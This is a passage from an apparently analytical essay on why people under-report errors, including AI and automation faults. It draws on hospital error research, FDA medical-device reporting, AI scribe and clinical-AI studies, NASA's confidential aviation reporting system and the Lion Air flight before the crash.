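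An invented example shows how this could produce a tenfold difference. Suppose two units each make 200 drug errors a year. If staff disclose 5% of them in the punitive unit and 50% in the open one, the records will show 10 errors in the first and 100 in the second. Even if the open unit made only half as many errors, it would still record 50 to the punitive unit's 10, so a hospital that rewarded low error counts would reward the punitive unit.

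Eight units is a small sample, and good managers might have differed from bad ones in other ways, such as how closely they watched for errors. But hospital administrators have also described the problem. Of the 34 interviewed for the inspector general's 2012 investigation, 10 said their data could be hard to interpret, for example because a rise in reports might mean either more incidents or better reporting. Companies that count reports of AI errors face the same ambiguity.

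Edmondson's study also suggests how self-blame could accompany silence without causing it. A manager who humiliates people after errors may make them both doubt themselves and fear reporting. Nurses interviewed for *Factors associated with reporting nursing errors in Iran* said that others humiliated them and created "feelings of incompetence", and that they also feared legal action and losing their jobs. A survey of such nurses would probably find that those who felt incompetent reported less, even if fear alone kept them quiet. Comparing nurses under the same manager would help to separate the effects of self-doubt and fear.

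### What people say they would do

Surveys about future errors are especially poor at predicting whether people will stay silent, because people describe themselves as more open than they are. In Bany Hamdan and colleagues' survey, 84% rejected the idea of hiding or denying an error to protect themselves. Yet in one study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. The Jordanian survey found a similar gap within the same group of nurses. When a patient had received the wrong treatment, 52.5% thought they should always report it, but only 26.2% said they always did.

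The gap may be just as wide among doctors. Relias Media's *73% of physicians discuss mistakes with colleagues* describes a survey about a hypothetical patient given the wrong antibiotic. In it, 77% of physicians said they would discuss the error if it did no harm, 87% if it did minor harm and 94% if it did major harm. Lauris Kaldjian, one of the researchers, said he would find this encouraging "if that is a true representation" of how physicians respond. Among Wu and colleagues' house officers, whose mistakes were real and mostly had serious consequences, 54% had discussed the mistake with the senior physician. The 40-point difference between 94% and 54% is only a rough indication of how much people overestimate their openness, because the two surveys asked about different conversations.

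Like the imagined mistakes in the loan studies, a hypothetical prescription may give people little reason to feel ashamed. A survey of people's intentions to report could therefore find no effect of shame simply because no respondent felt any.

In the hospital research, shame is the kind of self-blame most strongly linked to staying silent about errors, but the evidence for that link comes from a handful of interviews. The shame in those interviews was at least as much about being seen to have failed as about believing oneself permanently incompetent. Guilt about a particular act appears both in reports that staff filed and in the accounts of people who corrected their own practice. The evidence that fear of punishment reduces reporting is much stronger than the evidence that shame or guilt does.

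A better test would combine two methods that hospital researchers have so far used separately. Investigators could find errors by reading medical records, as the inspector general's staff did, but within days instead of years. They could then ask the people involved, in confidence, what they thought caused each error and what they feared would happen if they reported it. Comparing the answers with the reports already on file would show whether people who blamed themselves reported less often than those who blamed something else, and whether fear explained the difference. The investigators would have to copy the reports before the interviews, since asking someone about an unreported error might well prompt them to report it.

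## Medical devices and clinical AI: when a fault is recorded as the user's error

Most of the mistakes in the hospital research did not involve a faulty machine. When something goes wrong with an infusion pump or an AI-written note, the clinician can blame the pump or the AI instead of themselves. But health professionals are more likely to blame themselves for errors than the equipment, according to *Do It By Design*, a 1990s primer for manufacturers and hospitals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

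This is a direct statement that machine faults lead to self-blame. The FDA gave no figures for it, but it did give reasons. Flaws in a device's controls and displays can be subtle, and clinicians are watching the patient, not the device. Their sense of professional responsibility also often stops them from blaming the device, and other people then blame them for errors that its design led them to make. A very good nurse could feel responsible for whatever a pump does to a patient, just as the loan officer feels answerable for every loan.

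The FDA advised hospitals to ask staff about problems with a device and find out how widespread those problems were. When a hospital tests a device, it should tell staff that it is not testing them. Otherwise, staff may keep quiet about errors because they expect their superiors to hear about their performance.

### One overdose, from the bedside to the database

The FDA's *Human Factors* web page gives an example of how to describe an incident. A nurse was changing the concentration of a drug in an infusion pump, which delivers fluid to a patient at a controlled rate. While programming a bolus (a single larger dose), she misunderstood the default settings and accepted the wrong value. The patient received three times the intended dose.

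A pump can deliver an overdose without anything breaking. It calculates the volume to deliver by dividing the dose by the drug's concentration. Suppose the doctor orders 2 mg and the syringe contains 3 mg per millilitre, but the pump is set to 1 mg per millilitre. The pump delivers 2 ml, which contains 6 mg.

A report of such an overdose has to go through several parties. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out what hospitals must report, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the manufacturers' duties.

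| Stage | What should happen | How "I pressed the wrong thing" can end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside | The nurse tells the hospital about the overdose | She corrects the setting and resolves to be more careful |
| Hospital | It reports a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer | Managers treat the overdose as a nursing error and not as a device problem |
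| Manufacturer | It investigates, and reports deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA | Engineers find that the pump works as designed |
| FDA database | Regulators and researchers look for similar cases | The entry mentions the nurse's mistake but not the default settings |

If the patient recovers without serious injury, the hospital doesn't have to report the incident to anyone outside. It doesn't have to report malfunctions either, though it can do so voluntarily. Deaths and serious injuries are reportable even when they result from "user error", as *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), guidance written for the FDA, notes. A manager who doesn't know this may file the overdose as a staff matter.

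The FDA says that people who report events often leave out details that would help identify the cause. "Nurse gave three times the prescribed dose" would be accurate but useless to an engineer. Even the FDA's own example of a good description says that the nurse "misunderstood" the settings, not that the settings were misleading. But it mentions the settings, so the manufacturer knows to examine them.

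A manufacturer may also need to question the user. DarioHealth, which makes a blood glucose monitor, wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. According to another report, the user never answered repeated messages. Someone who has decided they misused a device might see no point in replying, but they might equally be busy, ill or annoyed.

The entry then goes into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. These categories describe what happened to the device or the patient, so anyone who wants to know why has to rely on the written description.

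### Why the regulator speaks of "use error"

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as something a user did or failed to do that the manufacturer did not expect and that led to a result the user did not expect. The result must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and device failure must not have been its only cause. The definition leaves open who was at fault. The FDA uses a separate term, abnormal use, for deliberate or reckless misuse.

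The trade magazine MDDI reported that the FDA replaced "user error" with "use error" to place more of the responsibility on manufacturers. It quoted Peter Carstensen, an FDA engineer, as saying that use error contributed to more than a third of device incidents. Another trade publication, Today's Medical Developments, says the newer term makes the device responsible for the user's mistakes, which goes further than the FDA's definition. The publication also counts misreading a display as the user's fault, but the FDA gives an example of someone misreading a display because it is hard to read.

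That example is one of several invented ones that show how the FDA wants manufacturers to treat users' explanations:

| What the user did | The user's explanation | The cause the FDA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a patient's weight in pounds | Did not realise that the device used only kilograms | The user could not tell which unit the device accepted |
| Failed to notice that the device had dropped new settings | Presumed that it had kept them | The device did not inform the user that it had gone back to the old settings |
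| Switched an alarm off permanently | Thought they were pausing it | The user confused the "pause" and "off" controls, despite a label |

A nurse could summarise any of these errors as "I wasn't paying attention". The FDA suggests changing the device, such as by making the weight units easier to see. It generally prefers redesign to warnings and training, because people forget their training and may not have the instructions to hand.

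The FDA's 2016 guidance deals with self-blame only indirectly, in its advice on interviewing people who have tried out a device. The interviewer should ask how each error happened and accept the answer without judgement. But the FDA warns that users sometimes don't notice their errors, can't explain them or give unhelpful explanations, so an interviewer who hears "I was careless" has reason to keep investigating.

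The FDA also wants manufacturers to test a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. In one of its hypothetical examples, three people start flushing a drip line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who avoided the error say the same. A hospital that heard from only one of the three could easily conclude that the nurse had been careless.

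Asking users what they think of a device can also miss its faults. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, researchers watched nurses operate a pump. The nurses generally found it user-friendly and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors, but they had near misses and failures, and the researchers identified flaws in the pump's interface.

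The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updates the definitions and documentation advice but keeps the overall approach. The older term, "user error", is still in use; Babic and colleagues list it among the factors that can make an event reportable.

### Infusion pumps and the same mistake in many hospitals

Some hospital patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump that staff have programmed. *Reducing number entry errors* cites an estimate that avoidable programming errors on one model of these pumps killed between 65 and 667 people a year in the United States. The estimated risk of death was between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 338,800.

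At those rates, a hospital that connected 1,000 patients a year to the pump would expect one such death every 33 to 339 years, so most of its nurses would never see one. If a death did occur, the hospital's records would show a single nurse who had typed the wrong number and give no sign that the same thing was happening elsewhere. Finding the pattern would require combining reports from many hospitals, and each nurse or manager who accepted "human error" as the explanation would make it harder to find.

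The FDA did eventually receive reports about infusion pumps, 56,000 of them between 2005 and 2009, according to *Ambulatory chemotherapy*. The paper attributes the most common incidents to defects in the pumps' software, user interface, or mechanical or electrical parts. In one type of software fault, a pump could register a rate of 10 ml an hour as 100.

If an infusion pump registered an extra zero, the fault would be very hard to distinguish from a typing mistake. Suppose a nurse sets a 240 ml bag to run for 24 hours at 10 ml an hour, but the pump registers 100. The bag empties in less than two and a half hours. When the nurse returns, the screen shows 100, just as it would if they had pressed the zero twice. Few people can remember which keys they pressed hours earlier, and most have mistyped a number before, so the nurse has good reason to suspect their own typing. Subpostmasters faced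 the same difficulty when Horizon recorded a deposit twice. If twenty nurses reported an extra zero on the same model, engineers would have a reason to test the keypad and the software.

Even when the nurse did press the wrong key, the design may be at fault for letting the mistake through. Kaye and Crowley considered some errors, such as hitting the key next to the intended one, essentially unavoidable, and wanted devices to keep them from causing harm. *Reducing number entry errors* proposes that devices detect and block badly formed numbers immediately. It estimates that this would roughly halve the chance of a tenfold dosing error, though there was no evidence yet from real use. The paper also says that a warning beep might make an error embarrassingly obvious, and that the resulting stress might lead to more errors.

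Kaye and Crowley describe how manufacturers of a simpler device, the blood glucose monitor, eliminated a repeated user error. People using early monitors had to time a chemical reaction themselves, and they often did it badly, which made the results inaccurate. Any one of them could have blamed their own timekeeping and resolved to be more careful. Later monitors timed the reaction automatically.

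### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

Babic and colleagues analysed 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The count depends on which devices researchers include and how they match them to reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only 489 reports, concerning 36 of the 691 devices it covered. The other 655 devices had no reports, which may be because they are safe or little used, or because their users don't report problems.

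Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports that Babic and colleagues analysed. Most of the reports concerned either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or DarioHealth's glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may simply have especially diligent manufacturers. A high count of reports can be a sign of openness, as with Edmondson's hospital units.

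Many reports lacked basic information:

| Missing information | Reports about AI devices | Reports about devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts of blank and "no information" entries for that question add up to 610 of the 943 reports, or 65%. Either way, researchers often can't tell whether a clinician or a patient made the report, so the database is poorly suited to studying how clinicians explain AI errors.

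The manufacturer or reporter had classified 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. The only other options were injury and death, so "malfunction" may mean little more than that nobody was hurt, and the higher share is weak evidence that people readily blame AI. The figures also leave out people who blamed themselves and told no one. The classifications can be wrong too. Both deaths in the AI reports involved users of the glucose monitor, and according to the reports themselves, neither death was related to the device.

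Some AI errors don't look like malfunctions. An AI system may work less well on patients who differ from those in its training data. In a hypothetical example, an image reader trained mostly on older patients misses a tumour in a younger one, and the radiologist misses it too. The software hasn't crashed or shown an error message, and the radiologist knows that finding tumours is their job. Someone would have to compare many younger patients' scans to recognise the AI's weakness.

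Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and how people applied AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. Yet *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that manufacturers listed user errors as a potential risk for only 30 of 691 devices. A clinician who makes such an error may therefore have had no warning that others were likely to make it.

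The FDA requires reports from manufacturers but only encourages them from individual health professionals, patients and carers, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The researchers had to screen reports by hand because the naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI.

### Errors that clinicians correct without reporting

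AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used them said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, 38% said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said they were more common when the patient had a complex medical history. Some doctors therefore attributed errors to the consultation rather than to themselves, which is some evidence against self-blame, though they were describing errors they had caught.

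Reporting every such error would be impractical. A doctor who saw 30 patients a day and found errors in 10–30% of the notes would have three to nine to report. At ten minutes a form, that would take 30 to 90 minutes a day. Most doctors would just correct the notes, whoever they thought was at fault.

In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They had a dedicated survey for recording omissions, inventions and other errors, and for rating each one's potential harm. They evaluated 356 notes, or 4.7%. The researchers also had the scribe company's figures on how much text physicians had edited. Such figures could reveal faults without anyone filing a report or deciding who was to blame, although physicians also edit notes for style.

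Edits can't reveal errors the doctor missed. In the British survey, 41% of the doctors corrected nearly all of the scribe's documentation, but 16% corrected 10% of it or less. The second group may have had a better scribe or read less carefully.

Experiments with physicians suggest that unnoticed errors could be common. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports one in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug to be more effective for them, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. Like the insurance clerk who deferred to the software, these physicians did not notice an error to report.

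Research on AI scribes has so far focused on time saved and the quality of notes. According to the commentary *AI Scribes* (2026), researchers have only begun to study what causes errors and what harm they do. The scribe studies described here count errors and corrections, so they can't show whether doctors who miss an AI error blame themselves, or whether self-blame makes them less likely to report it.

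One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a psychiatrist who trusts an AI system and whose patient then dies by suicide. "It's still the psychiatrist's fault," the doctor said, because the psychiatrist was supposed to be overseeing the system. Others were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. The first doctor was describing a psychiatrist's duty, not a feeling of incompetence.

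*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the opposite worry, that doctors who share responsibility with developers and hospitals may feel less accountable and so check the AI's advice less carefully. These doctors might blame themselves less for an error but also be less likely to notice it.

### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier evidence from experiments in the United States that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject an AI's recommendation. Doctors may instead expect more legal trouble if they follow an AI's unusual advice and it turns out to be wrong. The paper's own randomised trial extended the question to legal systems in which court-appointed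 experts, not jurors, determine liability. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that following the advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

A doctor who followed bad advice from an AI has a reason to mention the AI in an incident report, since the advice may help their defence. A doctor who wrongly overruled good advice has more to fear from a report, but in that case the AI made no error. When a doctor rightly overrules bad advice, the patient comes to no harm and the doctor has little to fear legally. A report of this near miss would be valuable to the AI's developer, but hospital staff often don't think of near misses as reportable.

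Fear of liability therefore does not necessarily stop doctors from speaking up about AI errors, but their decisions depend on what they believe courts will do. Half of the general practitioners in the British survey were slightly concerned about the legal risks of using scribes. Doctors who learn that overruling an AI is legally riskier than following it may follow it more often, and so approve more of its errors. If Norman's keyboard story is a guide, they may then blame themselves for those errors.

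## Aviation: pilots' locus of control and confidential reporting

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, watching the autopilot for much of each flight and taking over if it does something wrong. Psychologists have studied how strongly pilots believe that safety depends on their own actions, a belief called an internal locus of control. This research measures a general belief, so it is only indirect evidence on whether people blame themselves for automation errors.

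Aviation also offers some evidence on whether self-blame keeps people silent. Since 1976, the United States has run a confidential reporting system that protects people who report their own mistakes, and some of the reports come from pilots who blame themselves for not noticing what the autopilot was doing.

### Pilots who feel in control admit to fewer hazardous events

Rotter's questionnaire asks about life in general, so researchers who study accidents have written narrower ones. *Assessing Locus of Control in Pilots* draws on a safety questionnaire that Jones and Wuebker published in 1985 and a version for pilots that David Hunter published in 2002. A pilot who thinks careful flying prevents most accidents gives internal answers, while one who attributes accidents to luck gives external ones. Hunter scored the two beliefs separately, so a pilot could score high on both.

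About 480 pilots answered Hunter's questions. *Aviation safety locus of control in Indian aviators* summarises the pattern found with the scale. Pilots with a more external locus tend to be resigned, believing that little they do will make a difference, while those with a more internal locus tend to be involved in fewer hazardous events.

Later studies mostly found similar results. Among 205 Indian Army aviators, those with a more external locus of control had been involved in more hazardous events. Among US Army aviators, several measures of locus of control correlated with recent accidents, but only one correlated with accidents over a whole career. If a lasting belief made pilots prone to accidents, the correlation should show up over a career too. Perhaps having an accident changes a pilot's beliefs about control, at least for a while.

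Experience may also change pilots' locus of control. PsyPost's *Pilots with more flight hours have a greater internal locus of control* describes a large survey of European pilots, in which those with more flying hours felt more in control. Flying may teach pilots how much they can control, or pilots who feel helpless may give up flying early.

The link between an internal locus of control and fewer hazardous events may reflect underreporting rather than safer flying, because pilots usually report both their beliefs and their own close calls. Suppose two groups of pilots each average ten close calls per pilot. If the external pilots admit to eight, while the internal pilots feel responsible for theirs and admit to only five, the internal pilots will look safer without being so. The Indian Army results give some reason to worry about this, because aviators with a more internal locus also scored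 higher on denial. But they scored higher on safety orientation too, so they may really have been safer.

### Does an internal locus mean self-blame?

Western News' *Experience matters when it comes to pilot control* (2019) reports that pilots with more flying hours are less likely to blame external problems when they get into difficulty. This finding is the closest the pilot research comes to self-blame, but it describes a general tendency.

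Pilots can hold themselves responsible without feeling incompetent. The article also says that experienced pilots take more steps to prevent accidents, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought they were bad at flying. In Janoff-Bulman's terms, an internal locus seems closer to behavioural self-blame ("I should have checked the setting") than to characterological self-blame.

One experiment examined locus of control in people with a supposed AI adviser. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, gave 171 volunteers a card game. Players saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a hidden fifth card was higher or lower than the fourth. Some got a suggestion they believed came from an AI algorithm, some got one they believed came from earlier players, and the rest got none. The suggestions were random, and so was the feedback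 on whether each guess was right.

People with a more internal locus of control agreed with slightly fewer of the suggestions, whether these supposedly came from an AI or from other people. The link was weak, with locus of control explaining about 3% of the variation in agreement, and chance alone would produce a link this strong about 8% of the time. It is also unclear how much anyone followed the advice, because a player who ignored ten random suggestions would still agree with about five, and players in the AI group agreed with 5.02 on average.

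Sharan and Romano suggest that people with an internal locus of control may avoid advice to protect their self-esteem, because they would blame themselves for trusting a suggestion that turned out to be wrong. This would be a clear case of an AI's error leading to self-blame, but the researchers did not ask players whom they blamed. If this explanation is right, people with an internal locus might have fewer AI errors to blame themselves for, because they would rely on the AI less.

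### Reporting is missing from the research

According to one of the researchers, quoted by PsyPost, earlier studies had linked an internal locus in pilots to better perception of risk, fewer accidents, less burnout and safety-related behaviour such as attending safety clinics. Filing reports is not among them. None of the findings on pilots described here is based on how often they reported faults, so the findings can't show whether an internal locus makes pilots more or less likely to speak up.

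Pilots who think their actions matter could plausibly report more or less often than others. They may expect a report to change something, but they may also prefer to deal with the problem alone by watching the autopilot more closely. Newer research on nurses defines an internal safety locus as the belief that safety depends on colleagues' behaviour as well as one's own. People who believe this have more reason to warn others, since being careful themselves would solve only part of the problem.

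Studies of whistleblowing are more directly relevant to reporting. *Ethical Judgment and Whistleblowing Intention* (2003) surveyed 306 Chinese managers and professionals. It found that locus of control affected how strongly people's judgement that whistleblowing was ethical was linked to their intention to do it. For example, two managers might both think it right to report a fraud, but only the one who expects a report to achieve something might plan to make it. Later studies of locus of control and whistleblowing have had inconsistent results.

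Even a consistent result would be hard to apply to overseers. Whistleblowers usually expose someone else's wrongdoing, whereas an overseer who approved an AI's error also has to reveal their own lapse. The managers also said what they intended to do, not what they had done, and hospital staff report far fewer errors than they say they should.

### How a pilot can report a mistake without being punished

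The US confidential reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

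The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that this role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it, including controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

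The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the reporting process. The pilot describes the incident on a form, online or on paper, and fills in a strip with their name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident and, if so, passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

With any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the pilot or other people. The pilot then holds the only proof of who filed the report, so NASA can't reveal the name even under pressure.

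NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, to work on the reports. They send alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, add reports to a public database and publish extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It may still learn about a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude on radar. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions. The pilot has to prove that they reported the incident within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, which is why they need the returned strip.

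| The incident | Does NASA remove the name? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental violation, reported within ten days | Yes | Yes |
| An accidental violation, reported later | Yes | No |
| A deliberate violation | Yes | No |
| A violation by someone the FAA had found in violation within the previous five years | Yes | No |
| A case that reveals a lack of qualification or competence | Yes | No |
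| An accident | No | No |
| A crime | No | No |

These rules could reverse the usual effect of self-blame on reporting. A pilot who thinks "I broke the altitude limit" gains protection from a penalty by filing a report, while one who blames only the software has no penalty to avoid. In terms of the first section's formula, people might report a larger share of the errors they blame on themselves than of those they blame on the machine.

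The waiver's competence exclusion matters more for pilots who doubt their own ability. "I was careless this time" describes an accidental violation, which the waiver covers, while "I'm not good enough to do this job" sounds like a case it excludes. The pilot's own opinion doesn't decide whether the waiver applies, and the FAA can't use the report as evidence in either case, but that may not reassure a pilot who feels incompetent.

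### Over 100,000 reports a year

NASA said in April 2026 that it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), published by ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. In February 2026, NASA received only 8,846 reports, of which pilots filed 69% and mechanics 3%.

NASA issued 36 alerts that month. Five concerned aircraft or their equipment, while 13 concerned airports and their procedures. Over 50 years, the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA also uses the reports in research, but most pilots who report a fault are unlikely to see an alert about it.

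The volume of reports shows that many aviation workers are willing to report, including about their own mistakes. The share of incidents they report is unknown because nobody knows how many incidents there are. The volume also doesn't show that the waiver is why they report, because the FAA offered incentives from the start, so there is no earlier period without them for comparison.

### Admitting a lapse and exposing a fault in the same report

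An autopilot has several modes that control the aircraft in different ways. If it switches mode and the crew don't notice, the aircraft may do something they don't expect. NASA's *Awareness and Actions a' La Mode* (2018) reprints reports from four crews who had trouble of this kind.

One crew was descending towards Denver in a Boeing 737. The autopilot was supposed to keep the aircraft at or above 17,000 feet until it passed a certain point, but the autopilot switched to a simpler mode. The aircraft had sunk to nearly 16,000 feet before the pilots noticed. The captain switched off the autopilot and climbed back to 17,000 feet before reaching the point.

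The captain admits in the report that the crew did not notice the change in time. The captain also complains that the software is "not the best" and that no sound warns pilots when the mode changes, so they have to watch it "like a hawk". The first officer adds that the aircraft "constantly" left the correct mode for no reason. An engineer who read only "crew descended below assigned altitude" would have no fault to investigate. From the full reports, the engineer would learn that the mode often changes by itself, without an audible warning.

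The pilots had reason to write about the software because they could describe the incident in their own words. A form that asked them to choose between "crew error" and "equipment failure" would have recorded only one of the two. The pilots also wrote separately, and only the first officer claimed that the fault was common.

Other crews in the same issue mainly blamed themselves. The captain of a small jet wrote that it had climbed instead of descending because neither pilot had noticed a change of mode. By the time they noticed, they were about 900 feet too high and had lost about 20 knots of speed. The captain also wrote that pilots need to remember their primary duty to fly and monitor the aircraft. A captain approaching New York's JFK airport, who had been looking out for another aircraft, wrote of a similar change, "I didn't catch it."

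These pilots blamed an automation problem on their own lapse and reported it anyway, so self-blame does not always lead to silence. Many of the pilots quoted in NASA's *New Year's Resolutions* (2026) also resolved to do a task differently after an incident. The insurance clerk might make the same kind of correction privately, but these pilots also told someone. Pilots who made the same resolution and told no one do not appear in the newsletter.

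NASA's own comments also emphasize the crew's part in the problem. NASA introduces the small jet's report by saying that the crew failed to detect a mode change, and it urges pilots to know their many operating modes intimately. This is useful advice for pilots, who can't redesign the autopilot. But a reader could conclude that the remedy is more vigilance, even though the Denver first officer had wished for better software.

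NASA's newsletter *Callback* may still make self-blame less likely by showing readers that others have had the same trouble. NASA tells them that many pilots have wondered "What is it doing now?" A pilot who reads this after missing a mode change is less likely to feel like the only one, which is how subpostmasters who called the Horizon helpdesk often felt. NASA says *Callback* is read more than 1.5 million times a year.

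### Incidents that the system is likely to miss

According to *Get Out of Jail Free*, a page from the aviation podcast Ready For Takeoff, the people who file reports are not a random sample of those who have incidents, and NASA cautions against using the reports for statistics.

ACSF faced a similar problem with the counts from a separate reporting programme. Its members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the January count, or that safety might have improved, but it acknowledges that people may have been reporting less. Edmondson's hospital units showed how easily less reporting can be mistaken for better safety.

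The waiver probably also affects which incidents pilots report. According to the podcast page, people often report because they have accidentally broken a rule. In all four cases in NASA's issue on autopilot modes, the aircraft had strayed from its assigned altitude or route. NASA chose these cases for a newsletter, so they can't show what is typical, but they are the sort of incident that the waiver encourages pilots to report.

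Suppose an autopilot drops out of the correct mode 100 times, and crews catch it 90 times before the aircraft goes off course. Only the other ten crews risk a penalty. If half of them report, along with 5% of the crews who caught the problem in time, NASA will receive about ten reports. Engineers might then think that crews usually miss the mode change, and they would know about only a tenth of the cases.

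Removing names also limits follow-up. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, an engineer with a new question about the Denver descent can't ask the captain, so NASA has to think of its questions before then. A company with an internal system can go back to the person months later, but people may tell it less.

The waiver also does little for pilots who fear losing their right to fly for medical reasons. It covers accidental violations, whereas lying to an aviation doctor would be deliberate. A pilot with depression may hide it out of fear for their career, whether or not they blame themselves for being ill.

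### The flight before the Lion Air crash

On 28 October 2018, the captain of a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta successfully handled a dangerous malfunction but reported only part of it. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same Boeing 737 MAX, encountered the same malfunction and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers both flights.

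The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. Engineers in Denpasar had just replaced the sensor on the captain's side, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn pilots that the wings are about to lose lift, started as the aircraft left the ground and did not stop until it landed about 96 minutes later.

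The captain compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and let the first officer fly. MCAS then pushed the nose down several times, and the first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold. The captain stopped this by using two switches to cut off the automatic adjustment of the tail. When he restored it a few minutes later, the nose went down again, so he cut it off for the rest of the flight.

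After landing, he spoke to an engineer and filled in the maintenance log. He also filed an electronic safety report and sent the same information to the manager on duty.

| What happened on the flight | In the maintenance log? | In the safety report? |
|---|---|---|
| The airspeed readings disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| The altitude readings disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| A warning light for the control system came on | Yes | No |
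| The automatic adjustment ran the wrong way | No | Yes |
| The stick shaker ran for the whole flight | No | No |
| The crew switched off the automatic adjustment | No | No |

The captain left out the stick shaker because he thought it was a result of the airspeed problem. KNKT attributes the incomplete log to the captain not fully understanding how the faults and their effects were connected. He could not have named MCAS as the cause, because the pilots' manuals did not mention it.

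This explanation does not involve self-blame. The captain's safety report blamed the difference in speed readings, a fault in the aircraft, but he still left out facts the engineers needed. An overseer can therefore blame the machine and still file a report that does not lead anyone to the fault.

Fear of criticism is another conceivable reason. The captain had continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker running because none of the three checklists he used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called this decision "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 27 cases since 2001 in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or soon after take-off, and crews continued to their destination in only five, including this one. A fuller report might have raised questions about his decision to continue. But KNKT does not suggest that he was hiding anything, and he reported the flight in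 several ways that night, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

The aircraft's displays better explain what he wrote down. All three problems in the log had appeared as a message or a warning light. The 737 MAX should also have shown a message that its two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, this message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT thinks the crew would most likely have logged the message if they had seen it. The procedure for that message would then have required engineers to check the sensor readings, a step that the procedures for the logged problems did not include.

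Incomplete logs also seem to have been common at the airline. Pilots were supposed to enter fault codes to help engineers find the right repair, but none of the log pages that KNKT received contained any. KNKT also thought that Lion Air spent too little time training staff to identify hazards. The refresher course, held every three years, included 30 minutes on risk management.

The captain filed the safety report outside office hours, and the right department did not acknowledge it until about 8:30 the next morning, after the crash. The duty manager had seen the same information earlier but took it for an everyday technical problem. A confidential system like NASA's could not have replaced the log, because the aircraft flew again within hours. The FAA says its programme does not remove the duty to make other required reports.

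A complete log might not have prevented the crash. In the cockpit recording, the second crew did not discuss the earlier problems that were in the log. KNKT lists the missing information as one of nine unranked contributing factors. Five of the others concern the aircraft's design, certification, manuals or training guidance.

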